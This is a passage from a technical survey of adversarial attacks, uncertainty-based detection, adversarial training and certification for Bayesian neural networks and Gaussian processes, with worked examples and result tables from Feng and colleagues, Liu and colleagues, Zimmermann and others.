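The code left the batch-normalisation layers in training mode, where each prediction depends on the whole batch. Clean, noisy and adversarial images went through the network in separate batches. The score could therefore reflect differences between batches, which would not be available to a real system that receives these images mixed together.

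The other error affected the noisy images. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to [0, 1]. Almost every pixel became a 0 or a 1, so the noisy images were nearly identical to each other and had very low epistemic uncertainty. The noisy images counted as legitimate inputs, so the adversarial images looked uncertain by comparison.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of the legitimate images were noisy and that every adversarial image scored above all the noisy ones. An overall AUROC of 0.708 would then be the average of 1 against the noisy images and 0.416 against the clean photographs, so the detector would have been worse than chance at telling an attacked photograph from a clean one.

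After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, the detection result no longer held. Rejecting the most uncertain inputs didn't improve accuracy on the rest, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. A longer attack that also lowered the uncertainty made the detector reject clean photographs before adversarial ones.

### PGD+

For their own BNNs, Feng and colleagues designed PGD+, which runs in two stages:

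1. Run 40 steps of PGD on the loss of the averaged prediction, using the label that the BNN gave the original image.
2. From the resulting image, take 40 more steps that lower the total uncertainty, and keep the result within $\epsilon$ of the original image.

The attacker doesn't need to know the true label. The order of the stages matters, since lowering the uncertainty of an unaltered image would only make the BNN surer of its original answer. In the two-class case, if $p$ is the averaged probability of the true class, the uncertainty changes with $p$ at the rate

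$$\frac{d\mathcal{H}}{dp} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Below $p=0.5$ this is positive, so reducing the uncertainty reduces $p$ further and strengthens the error. Above 0.5 it is negative, so the second stage would push the prediction towards the right answer. PGD+ therefore relies on the first stage to change the predicted label. Feng and colleagues found PGD+ stronger than 80 steps of PGD on the label alone, and stronger than PGD on a weighted sum of the two goals.

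In 2018, Grosse and colleagues attacked the accuracy and uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier together. Feng and colleagues credit them with first showing that an attacker can defeat Bayesian detection. Grosse and colleagues' result matters because the argument for using uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs came from Gaussian processes. An attacker can lower a Gaussian process's variance by moving the input towards training points of another class.

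### Average selective accuracy

To score a detector, Feng and colleagues made a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain inputs, raising the share rejected from 0% to 99%, and measured accuracy on the rest at each step. The average selective accuracy is the mean of these accuracies.

If the BNN gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, a random detector keeps accuracy on the remaining inputs at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy rises to 100% by the time it has rejected half of the inputs. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first, so accuracy falls to 0%. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the best possible average accuracy and 12.5% as the worst.

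Those limits treat the curves as straight lines, which is slightly wrong. After a perfect detector has rejected a quarter of the inputs, 50 of every 75 that remain are clean, so its accuracy is 66.7% and not 75%. If $r$ is the share of inputs rejected, the exact averages are

$$\text{best} = \int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 \approx 84.7\%, \qquad \text{worst} = \int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5-r}{1-r}\,dr \approx 15.3\%$$

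The table gives the average selective accuracy of the small convolutional networks, in per cent, at the conventional radii.

| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion MNIST, FGSM | Fashion MNIST, PGD | Fashion MNIST, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Mean-field VI | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
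| Function-space VI | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |

Uncertainty helped against FGSM, a one-step attack, which agrees with Rawat and colleagues' finding. Some scores in the FGSM columns exceed 84.7 because the attack left some images correctly classified. Under PGD, the three approximate methods scored below 50, which is worse than rejecting inputs at random, even though PGD attacks only the label and not the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the three methods scored between 19.7 and 20.1 under PGD+.

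### The exception for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Feng and colleagues write that all methods fail under attack and come quite close to the minimum, which is accurate for the approximate methods but not for HMC on MNIST. HMC scored 60.2 there under PGD+, ten points better than random rejection. The HMC network's uncertainty must have been higher on many attacked images than on clean ones, because PGD had reduced its robust accuracy to 0.6%, too low for correct answers on attacked images to explain the score.

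The HMC network was also less confident in its mistakes. Feng and colleagues averaged the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows with the confidence of a wrong answer, over the same range of rejection rates. Under the PGD+ attack on MNIST, the average was 4.5 for HMC and between 10.0 and 10.8 for the other methods.

The HMC network's MNIST score of 60.2 is only about 30% of the way from random rejection to a perfect detector, and its Fashion MNIST score of 41.3 is worse than random. The MNIST score is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack might lower it. The second stage of PGD+ lowered the MNIST score by 21 points for function-space VI, 15 for mean-field VI and only 3 for HMC. Either the HMC network's uncertainty was hard to reduce within the perturbation ball, or the gradients guided the attack poorly. Feng and colleagues used no gradient-free attack, although Yuan and colleagues'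 genetic algorithm had already outperformed a short PGD run against HMC networks.

The sampler might bias the result in the other direction. If the HMC run used the short paths described in the appendix, a better chain might detect more attacks, because its networks would disagree more. The improvement may be small, though, since even the exact posterior of D'Angelo and Henning's ReLU networks was confident in some regions far from the data.

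The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Feng and colleagues make. Predictive uncertainty from dropout and variational inference does not usefully detect a competent attack at these radii, while HMC on MNIST gives a weak signal that nobody has tested with stronger attacks. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the other methods were less robust than HMC on these measures.

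### Attacks on the uncertainty alone

When a system acts on its uncertainty, an attacker can do damage without changing any predicted label. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, Galil and El-Yaniv showed this in 2021 for ordinary networks and Monte Carlo dropout. Their attack raises the model's uncertainty on correctly classified images and lowers it on misclassified ones.

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and is most uncertain about the 10 it gets wrong. A user who rejects the 10 most uncertain images has 100% accuracy on the rest. After the attack, the 10 most uncertain images are ones the network classifies correctly, so the user keeps 80 correct and 10 wrong answers, an accuracy of 88.9%. The accuracy over all 100 images is still 90%, so a test of robust accuracy would not detect the attack. The attacker needs the true labels, which a real attacker may not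 have.

Feng and colleagues attacked another use of uncertainty, recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes. They mixed equal numbers of MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST clothing images, with each dataset in turn as the unfamiliar one. Any class the network assigns to an unfamiliar image is wrong, so the system has to refuse to classify it. They altered only the unfamiliar images, using PGD steps that lowered the uncertainty. The table gives the average selective accuracy, in per cent.

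| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | Fashion MNIST, no attack | Fashion MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 | 47.2 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 20.0 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
| Mean-field VI | 83.9 | 18.0 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
| Function-space VI | 84.1 | 15.5 | 76.8 | 15.2 |

Without an attack, every method scored close to the best possible on MNIST. Under PGD, function-space VI fell to the worst possible score on both datasets, meaning it rejected nearly all the familiar images before any of the unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, all three approximate methods fell to about 15.3. HMC again did much better than the others, but was slightly worse than random this time.

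### Choosing the whole predictive distribution

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua put these attacks into one framework. The attacker chooses a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and looks for the input whose prediction comes closest to it:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y|x',D)\right)$$

For a classifier, if the target puts all the probability on class $c$, the objective becomes $-\log \bar p_c$, where $\bar p_c$ is the averaged probability of that class. This is a version of the usual targeted attack. A uniform target makes the BNN as uncertain as possible. The framework also covers regression, where the attacker might want to shift the mean, the variance or both.

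The gradient of this objective is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\nabla_{x'}\,p(y|x',w)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[p(y|x',w)\right]}\right]$$

where $w$ follows the posterior. A ratio of two sample averages is a biased estimate of the ratio of the true averages. With one sampled network, the estimate on average follows the gradient of the average loss, the wrong target in several early tests. The researchers remove the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines estimates from randomly chosen sample sizes so that their errors cancel on average.

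The researchers tested the attacks on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained with variational inference. The unfamiliar images were letters from A to J in a similar format. Before the attack, the BNN had low uncertainty on digits and higher uncertainty on letters. The attacks raised the uncertainty on digits and lowered it on letters, nearly removing the difference, with the total change limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5.

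This limit is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change with an L2 norm of 0.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels is 0.018 per pixel, while the conventional MNIST limit is 0.3 per pixel. The network was also tiny, so a larger one might be harder to fool. Raising the uncertainty on digits was easier than lowering it on letters, so an attacker may find it easier to make a system refuse legitimate inputs than accept unfamiliar ones. If a hospital or bank sends every refused case to a person, an attacker could overwhelm the staff without causing any wrong predictions.

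In their regression example, a winery reports chemical measurements to a rating agency, which uses a BNN to predict the wine's quality. The winery alters the measurements slightly, aiming to double the mean of the prediction and quadruple its variance. The predicted probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. The BNN became less certain, but its prediction had moved so far that the extra uncertainty would not protect the agency.

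The attacker may not need full access to the model. When the researchers used a BNN with a different architecture from the agency's to shift the predicted value of a wine, the attack worked almost as well as with full knowledge. With only a third of the training data, the attack was weaker but still effective.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

In 2022, Florian Tramèr proved that one can turn any detector that is robust at radius $\epsilon$ into a classifier that is robust at radius $\epsilon/2$ and labels every input. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag an adversarial input, not label it correctly.

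Take a system that accepts a clean image $x$ and classifies it correctly, and that either gives the right answer or refuses for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The new classifier handles an input $z$ as follows:

1. Search the ball of radius $\epsilon/2$ around $z$ for any point that the system accepts.
2. Output the system's answer at that point.

If an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $z$, the search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is in the ball and the system accepts it. Any point the search finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$, and so within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The system accepts that point, so its answer there must be right.

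The search is far too slow to run for images, because it has to find an accepted point in hundreds of dimensions even if there is only one. So detection could still be easier than classification for systems that people can run. But the result gives a quick way to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector accepted and correctly classified 90% of clean images and never accepted a wrong answer within 16/255 of them. The construction would then give a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best network on RobustBench in April 2026 reached 73.71% at that radius.

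Feng and colleagues conclude that a claim of strong detection deserves as much scrutiny as a claim of strong robust accuracy.

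## Adversarial training of Bayesian networks

Adversarial training of ordinary networks has held up well against competent attacks, while averaging over a posterior and rejecting uncertain inputs have not. Several groups have therefore trained distributions over weights on adversarial images, hoping that the random weights would add further protection. There is little evidence that they do, and some researchers doubt that the trained distribution is still a posterior.

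### An attacker inside the variational objective

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, kept the usual variational objective but let an attacker change each training image first:

$$\max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\log p(y_i|x_i',w)\right] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

The inner minimum finds the altered image $x_i'$ on which the sampled networks do worst on average. The outer maximum adjusts $q$, a distribution with an independent Gaussian for each weight, so that the networks do better on those images. The attacker must choose one perturbation for the whole distribution, without knowing which network will classify the image.

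The case for combining adversarial training with Bayesian networks is that both might make the loss less steep. At a small radius, an attack raises the loss by about $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, so adversarial training penalises large gradients at the training images. Liu and colleagues noted that on data such as CIFAR-10 the loss can still be steep at the test images. They hoped that random weights would help there, which they tested but didn't prove.

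### One training step

The algorithm alternates between attacking a batch of images and updating the weight distribution:

1. Run PGD on each image, drawing a new network from $q$ at every PGD step.
2. Draw random noise $\zeta$ from a standard Gaussian and set the weights to $w = \mu + e^{s}\zeta$, where $\mu$ is a weight's mean and $e^{s}$ its standard deviation.
3. Compute this one network's cross-entropy loss on the attacked images, and add the Kullback–Leibler term multiplied by $\alpha/N$.
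4. Follow the gradient of the total to update $\mu$ and $s$.

The factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues added it because the full penalty was too strong for small datasets or large networks.

For example, a logistic classifier could have a single weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, a standard Gaussian prior, 100 training examples and $\alpha = 1$. One example has input 1 and a positive label. The radius is 0.3, so the attacker lowers the input to 0.7. If the noise is 0.4, the sampled weight is $1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, and the probability of the true class falls from 0.77 on the original input to 0.70 on the attacked one.

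The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is −0.211. The gradient with respect to the mean is the same, and the gradient with respect to $s$ is $-0.211 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = -0.042$. The penalty adds 0.01 to the gradient for the mean and −0.0075 to the gradient for $s$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the mean rises from 1 to 1.020 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.5025.

### The first results

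Liu and colleagues used a VGG convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 143 classes. They used a smaller network for STL-10, which has 5,000 training images of 96 × 96 pixels. The table shows accuracy in per cent under PGD.

| Dataset | Radius | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
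| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2 | 59.9 |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| STL-10 | 0.07 | 7.0 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.02 | 7.5 | 24.6 |

Accuracy under attack rose by 8 to 17 points, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Training took little longer than ordinary adversarial training, although the method stores two numbers per weight. Averaging 10 to 20 networks was enough for a stable prediction.

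In the same experiments, a BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary network, and Liu and colleagues concluded that a BNN by itself has "no defense functionality". This finding predates the 2021 thesis that Feng and colleagues call the first negative evidence in the literature. In a transfer test that supported Liu and colleagues' conclusion, adversarial examples built for an undefended ordinary network did about 85% as much damage to the plain BNN as examples built for the BNN itself, and the reverse was also true.

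### The attack on Adv-BNN

Liu and colleagues' PGD attack sampled one network at each step. In *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019), Roland Zimmermann reran their evaluation with their published code and trained networks, then repeated it with gradients averaged over several sampled networks, which removes much of the sampling noise. His results cover only STL-10, because he found problems in the published implementation for the other two datasets.

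Zimmermann first exactly reproduced the original STL-10 figures under attack. He also retuned ordinary adversarial training for a stronger baseline and trained a new Adv-BNN with averaged gradients. All his attacks ran for 150 steps, and each BNN prediction averaged over 40 networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. An ordinary network has only one gradient, so the averaged columns don't apply to it.

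| STL-10 network | Clean | One sample, 0.035 | Averaged, 0.035 | One sample, 0.07 | Averaged, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original | 63.2 | 27.4 | – | 7.0 | – |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged gradients | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

Averaging the gradients cut Adv-BNN's accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3% at the smaller radius and from 21.1% to 8.6% at the larger one, slightly below the retuned baseline in both cases.

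Liu and colleagues tried to rule out a weak attack by running PGD for up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy hardly changed. But extra steps don't make up for noisy gradients. Suppose each step moves a pixel by a fifth of the radius and goes in the harmful direction 62% of the time. After either 100 or 1,000 steps, the pixel is on average 69% of the way from its original value to the harmful edge. If averaging raises the share of correct signs to 90%, the pixel gets about 97% of the way there.

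Adv-BNN may still have some advantage over ordinary adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 59.9%, against 53.9% for the retuned baseline, and ordinary adversarial training can trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy or the reverse. At a radius of 0.035, linear interpolation between the two ordinary networks in the table gives 28.5% robust accuracy at 59.9% clean accuracy, about two points below Adv-BNN's 30.3%. At 0.07 the difference is only 0.2 points.

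The Adv-BNN trained on averaged gradients beat the retuned baseline by 0.6 points at 0.035 and 2.6 points at 0.07. With 8,000 test images, sampling error alone gives each accuracy a standard error of up to about 0.5 points, so the first difference could easily be noise. The second is too large for that, but Zimmermann thought the advantage might only reflect the choice of training settings. His attack also averaged the networks' separate gradients, so the BNN accuracies could fall further under an attack that uses the loss of the averaged prediction.

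Feng and colleagues treat the comment as a refutation and mention no reply from Liu's group. They add that any remaining robustness may come entirely from the adversarial training. In 2021, Uchendu and colleagues also trained BNNs on iterative attacks and reported only small improvements.

### Information-gain training

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, accepted that adversarially trained BNNs are more robust but argued that the training is flawed because it can cause mode collapse, where the approximation covers only one of the posterior's many peaks. The sampled networks are then very similar, so averaging them helps little.

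Part of this problem in Adv-BNN comes from its design, because independent Gaussians cover only one peak of the posterior even when the training data are clean. Adversarial training may make the problem worse, but a richer family of distributions is needed either way.

Doan and colleagues' remedy prevents the collapse, so that the samples cover several peaks. It also adds a training objective that pushes the model to gain the same amount of information from an attacked image as from the original, based on the idea that a robust model should ignore perturbations.

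Information gain usually means the epistemic part of a BNN's uncertainty. Under that definition, matching it between clean and attacked images is not enough for robustness, because it is zero whenever the sampled networks agree, even if they all classify an attacked picture of a cat as a dog. The ordinary classification loss on attacked images has to prevent such errors.

*Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* proves that minimising its new objective brings the risk under attack close to the conventional empirical risk, the average loss on the training data. A small gap between the two is useful only if the conventional risk is low, and low training loss doesn't guarantee low loss on new images.

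The main empirical claim is that the method improves robustness by up to 20% over both adversarial training and Adv-BNN, under PGD at a radius of 0.035 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Adv-BNN's own ten-point lead on STL-10 was also measured under PGD at this radius, and disappeared when Zimmermann averaged the gradients over sampled networks. A gain under PGD is therefore convincing only if the attacker samples enough networks at each step, and a test with AutoAttack on a fixed set of sampled networks would be stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues discuss the method's objective but did not rerun its evaluation.

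### Whether the trained distribution is still a posterior

Feng and colleagues also object that Adv-BNN and information-gain training are not Bayesian inference. Variational inference works because of an identity:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D|w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)}_{\text{variational objective}} + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w|D)\right)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the variational objective must bring $q$ closer to the true posterior. In adversarial training, attacked images replace the original ones and change whenever $q$ changes, so the left side changes too. Training can then raise the objective because the attacks have become easier to classify, without bringing $q$ closer to the posterior for the original images. If training converges, $q$ approximates a posterior for the attacked images.

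The factor $\alpha$ in Adv-BNN is a separate departure from Bayes' rule that would matter even on clean data. Multiplying the penalty by $\alpha$ has the same effect as counting every training image $1/\alpha$ times. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the method treats 5,000 images as if they were 50,000, so it understates the uncertainty about the weights.

Giving each sampled network its own attacker partly answers the objection. The objective becomes

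$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} p(y_i|x_i',w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

The only change is that the minimum is now inside the expectation. Each setting of the weights then has a fixed likelihood, computed under the worst attack on that network. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior gives a robust posterior over the weights, which $q$ can approximate and a sampler such as HMC can target. Adv-BNN has no such likelihood for an individual network, because the attack on it depends on the other networks in $q$.

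*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) defines its robust posteriors through a worst-case loss of this kind and presents them as generalised Bayesian inference, which allows a loss function to take the place of the likelihood. Linear regression is a convenient place to start because the worst case has an exact formula. For a prediction $w \cdot x$, an attacker limited to $\epsilon$ per input can raise the squared error to

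$$\left(|y - w\cdot x| + \epsilon\,\|w\|_1\right)^2$$

so nobody has to search for the attack, and the result can't be an overestimate caused by a poor search. The paper derives guarantees on how these posteriors perform on new data.

A robust posterior of this kind is well defined, but its likelihood is not a probability distribution over labels. Suppose a network gives the positive class a probability of 0.70, and an attacker can shift the logit by 0.5 either way. The worst-case probability of the true label is 0.586 if that label is positive and 0.206 if it is negative. These add up to 0.79, not 1, so no process for generating labels could have these probabilities.

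This matters little if the goal is only correct labels under attack, since the original posterior assumes that inputs arrive unaltered. It matters more for estimating uncertainty about the weights, because the spread of $q$ no longer has its usual interpretation. Feng and colleagues' criticism is partly about this second use. They point out that earlier work on adversarially trained BNNs measured only accuracy and never tested the uncertainty estimates under attack.

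### Training with certified bounds

Matthew Wicker, Luca Laurenti and colleagues introduced a robust likelihood for deep BNNs in 2021. They replaced the exact minimum probability of the true class over the $\epsilon$-ball with a certified lower bound, computed by passing bounds on all allowed inputs through the network. Training on this bound doesn't depend on the strength of an attack, but a loose bound can underestimate the network's robustness and push training towards needlessly smooth functions.

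Feng and colleagues call the method clever but object that it doesn't approximate the standard posterior. They also found two familiar errors in its evaluation code. The attack applied the softmax twice and averaged the networks' separate gradients. They attribute HMC's robust accuracy of 40% on Fashion MNIST at a radius of 0.1 to these errors, and say it would be around 6% without them.

The correction shows that the 40% figure can't be trusted, but it isn't a reliable test of the training method. Feng and colleagues don't say whether they attacked Wicker's own network or whether the network they attacked was robustly trained. Their own HMC network, which had no adversarial training, kept 6.7% at the same radius, so the corrected estimate may come from that network. The errors also affect only the attack, not the method's certified results, because a correctly computed certificate is a lower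 bound on robustness that doesn't depend on any attack.

### A sampler for the attacker

*Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) takes a different approach: it treats the attack as random too, with a distribution on the attacked data. Ye and Zhu argue that training against a single worst case ignores test attacks outside the assumed limits, and that robustness may drop sharply against a stronger attacker.

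The method alternates between two random draws. Write $L(\tilde D, w)$ for the loss of a network with weights $w$ on attacked data $\tilde D$, and $c(\tilde D, D)$ for the cost of changing the original data that much:

$$p(w|\tilde D) \propto e^{-L(\tilde D,w)}\,p(w), \qquad p(\tilde D|w,D) \propto e^{+L(\tilde D,w) - \alpha\,c(\tilde D,D)}$$

The learner tends to draw weights that fit the attacked data, and the attacker tends to draw data that the current weights fit badly. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the attacker favours small changes. Alternating between conditional draws is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution.

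A published NeurIPS review judged the method slightly better than other adversarial-training baselines on Fashion MNIST and traffic signs. The reviewer also complained that the paper hadn't analysed the joint distribution that the two draws imply.

Seven years later, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proved that no joint distribution matches both the learner's rule and the attacker's rule. A joint distribution that matched the learner's rule would make attacked data less probable as the loss rises, whereas the attacker's rule makes the same data more probable.

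A small example, constructed here, illustrates the contradiction. Suppose there are two possible networks and two possible datasets, and each network has a loss of 0 on its own dataset and 1 on the other. The priors and costs are equal. The learner then draws the network that matches the current data with probability 73%, and the attacker draws the dataset that matches the current network with probability 27%. In a joint distribution, the share of matching pairs would be a single number, but in this procedure it is 73% after the learner's draw and 27% after the attacker's.

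The 2025 paper stresses that this is a formal criticism. The procedure might still train useful networks, but its samples aren't draws from any posterior.

### The attacker as a random channel

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua reply to the objection about Bayesian inference by changing the model instead of the data. They assume that a random channel $p(x'|x,w)$ turns each clean input $x$ into an attacked input $x'$. In their defence during training, the network labels $x'$, which nobody observes, so the likelihood averages over the possible attacks:

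$$p(y|x,w) = \int p(y|x',w)\,p(x'|x,w)\,dx'$$

This likelihood does sum to 1 over the labels, and Bayes' rule gives an ordinary posterior for the new model. The researchers approximate this posterior with mean-field VI. If the channel always produces the worst-case attack and a single best-fitting set of weights replaces the posterior, the method reduces to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

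The reply works for the model as written, but less well for the attacks used in practice. The channel can't depend on the true label, yet the usual attacks raise the loss on that label, and so does the worst-case attack in the reduction to adversarial training. The paper's learned attacker also takes the label as an input. When the channel depends on the label, the likelihood can again sum to less than 1, as in the example with 0.79. An attacker who raised the loss on the network's own predicted label would fit the model.

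The paper also describes a defence that leaves training unchanged and at prediction time estimates the clean input behind each attacked one. If clean inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the channel adds noise of standard deviation 0.5, an observed value of 2 most likely came from 1.6. For images, the method replaces the unknown clean input with training images, weighted by how likely the channel was to turn each one into the observed image. The offline version does this separately for each sampled network, and the online version also gives more weight to the networks that best explain the attacked image.

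### Experiments with the random channel

The classification tests used a small convolutional BNN on MNIST. Each attack changed an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the main defences. All the networks except the undefended BNN and the one using online reconstruction were trained on attacked images mixed with clean or merely noisy ones.

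| Training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BNN | 96 | 32 | 6 | 53 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87 | 44 | 14 | 60 |
| One-step attacks plus random noise | 96 | 81 | 67 | 84 |
| Mixture of one-step attacks and noise | 97 | 86 | 70 | 87 |
| Learned attacker | 96 | 81 | 60 | 83 |
| Online reconstruction, no robust training | 89 | 83 | 81 | 84 |

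The mixture kept 70% accuracy under a 50-step attack, though its training used only one-step attacks of size 1, half the size used in the test. That supports the claim that training against varied attacks helps with unfamiliar ones. Training only on attacked images did much worse. A BNN trained only on a learned attacker's images classified 59% of clean digits correctly.

The comparison with adversarial training is less impressive than it looks because the baseline trained on one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method uses multi-step PGD. The baseline reached only 14% accuracy under PGD, and adding Gaussian noise to the same one-step attacks raised this to 67%. The noise may have stopped the network from overfitting to one predictable attack, an effect that does not require Bayesian weights.

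The PGD+ column is also a weak test. The second stage of PGD+ is meant to lower uncertainty, but the 2025 version raises it when attacking digits, which pushes a confident wrong prediction back towards the decision boundary. This probably explains why the undefended BNN scored 53% under PGD+ but only 6% under PGD.

Online reconstruction has the best result under PGD, but even with only 5 sampled networks and 100 training images, it took about 2.5 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary prediction. The paper doesn't say whether the attacks took the reconstruction step into account. If they targeted only the underlying BNN, the 81% measures how well those attacks transfer, and an attack on the whole system could be more effective.

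The researchers tested uncertainty under attack, as Feng and colleagues had asked. They attacked a set of MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST images, raising the uncertainty on digits and lowering it on clothing, and rejected the more uncertain half of the images. The mixture and the learned attacker, combined with clean images, gave higher accuracy on the remaining half than either reconstruction method at every attack strength.

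The benefit carried over to regression. On a dataset of wine-quality scores, PGD raised the undefended BNN's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19. Under the same attack, the error was 6.46 with one-step adversarial training, 1.09 with the mixture and 0.90 with the learned attacker. These differences are large, but the attack's size of 2 is spread over only a handful of measurements, so it can change each one much more than it would change a pixel in an image.

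These experiments show that the method of generating attacks matters. Because every network was a BNN, the results don't show whether a distribution over weights does better than a single set of weights trained on the same attacks.

### Comparison with the best ordinary networks

The RobustBench record on CIFAR-10 is 73.71% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, or 0.031. Adv-BNN's published figure is 45.4% at 0.035. The slightly larger radius explains little of the 28-point gap, and Adv-BNN was tested with PGD on one sampled network per step, a much weaker attack than the AutoAttack used by RobustBench. Zimmermann gives no corrected CIFAR-10 figure, but on STL-10 the averaged attack lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy by another 7 points at 0.035.

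Adv-BNN used a 2018 training recipe and a much smaller network, so the gap doesn't show that random weights hurt. The closest available comparison is Zimmermann's retuned baseline, an ordinary network evaluated on the same dataset at the same radii. Its results differed from Adv-BNN's by at most a few points in either direction.

A BNN also needs 10 to 20 passes through the network for every prediction. An ordinary network with the same computation could be considerably larger, and the RobustBench record came from scaling up networks and training data. A fair test would compare an adversarially trained BNN with an ordinary network that uses the same total computation, and attack both with AutoAttack after fixing the BNN's sampled weights.

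## Proven bounds on the robustness of Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If a proof shows that no input in the ε-ball around an image changes the model's answer, then no attack at that radius can succeed on that image, whether or not it uses gradients. For example, if attacks leave a network with 60% accuracy and proofs cover 35% of the test images, its true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. An image without a proof may still be robust, because the proof method may be too imprecise to show it.

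### Two meanings of robustness

Let $T$ be the set of inputs an attacker can reach and $S$ the set of acceptable outputs. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties that one might want to prove. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network is safe on the whole of $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w\sim p(w|D)}\left(\forall x\in T:\ f^w(x)\in S\right)$$

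Decision robustness holds if the BNN's final answer, which comes from the averaged prediction, stays in $S$ for every input in $T$.

One example is the model $f(x) = wx$, where $w$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The attacker can choose any $x$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and an output is safe if it is at least 0.5. A sampled model is safe for every allowed $x$ if $0.8w \ge 0.5$, or $w \ge 0.625$, which has probability 0.773. The mean prediction is $x$, which is at least 0.8, so a decision based on the mean is always safe.

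The gap can be much larger. Suppose every network gives a score of 1 on the data, but off the data half have a slope of +10 and the other half have a slope of −10. An attacker who can move the input by 0.2 can lower any single network's score to −1, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, but the average score stays at 1. Probabilistic robustness therefore doesn't capture the cancellation of gradients, because it allows a different perturbation for each network.

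A high $P_{\text{safe}}$ doesn't guarantee a safe decision either. In a two-class problem, if 90% of the networks give the true class a probability of 0.51 and the rest give it zero, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9, but the average probability of the true class is 0.459, so the BNN predicts the wrong class.

### Certifying boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues bound both properties by dividing up the space of weights:

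1. Sample a set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it, so that each weight has a range.
2. Compute the range of outputs that any network in the box can produce on any input in $T$.
3. If the whole range is safe, add the box's posterior probability to the lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. If it is all unsafe, subtract that probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1.
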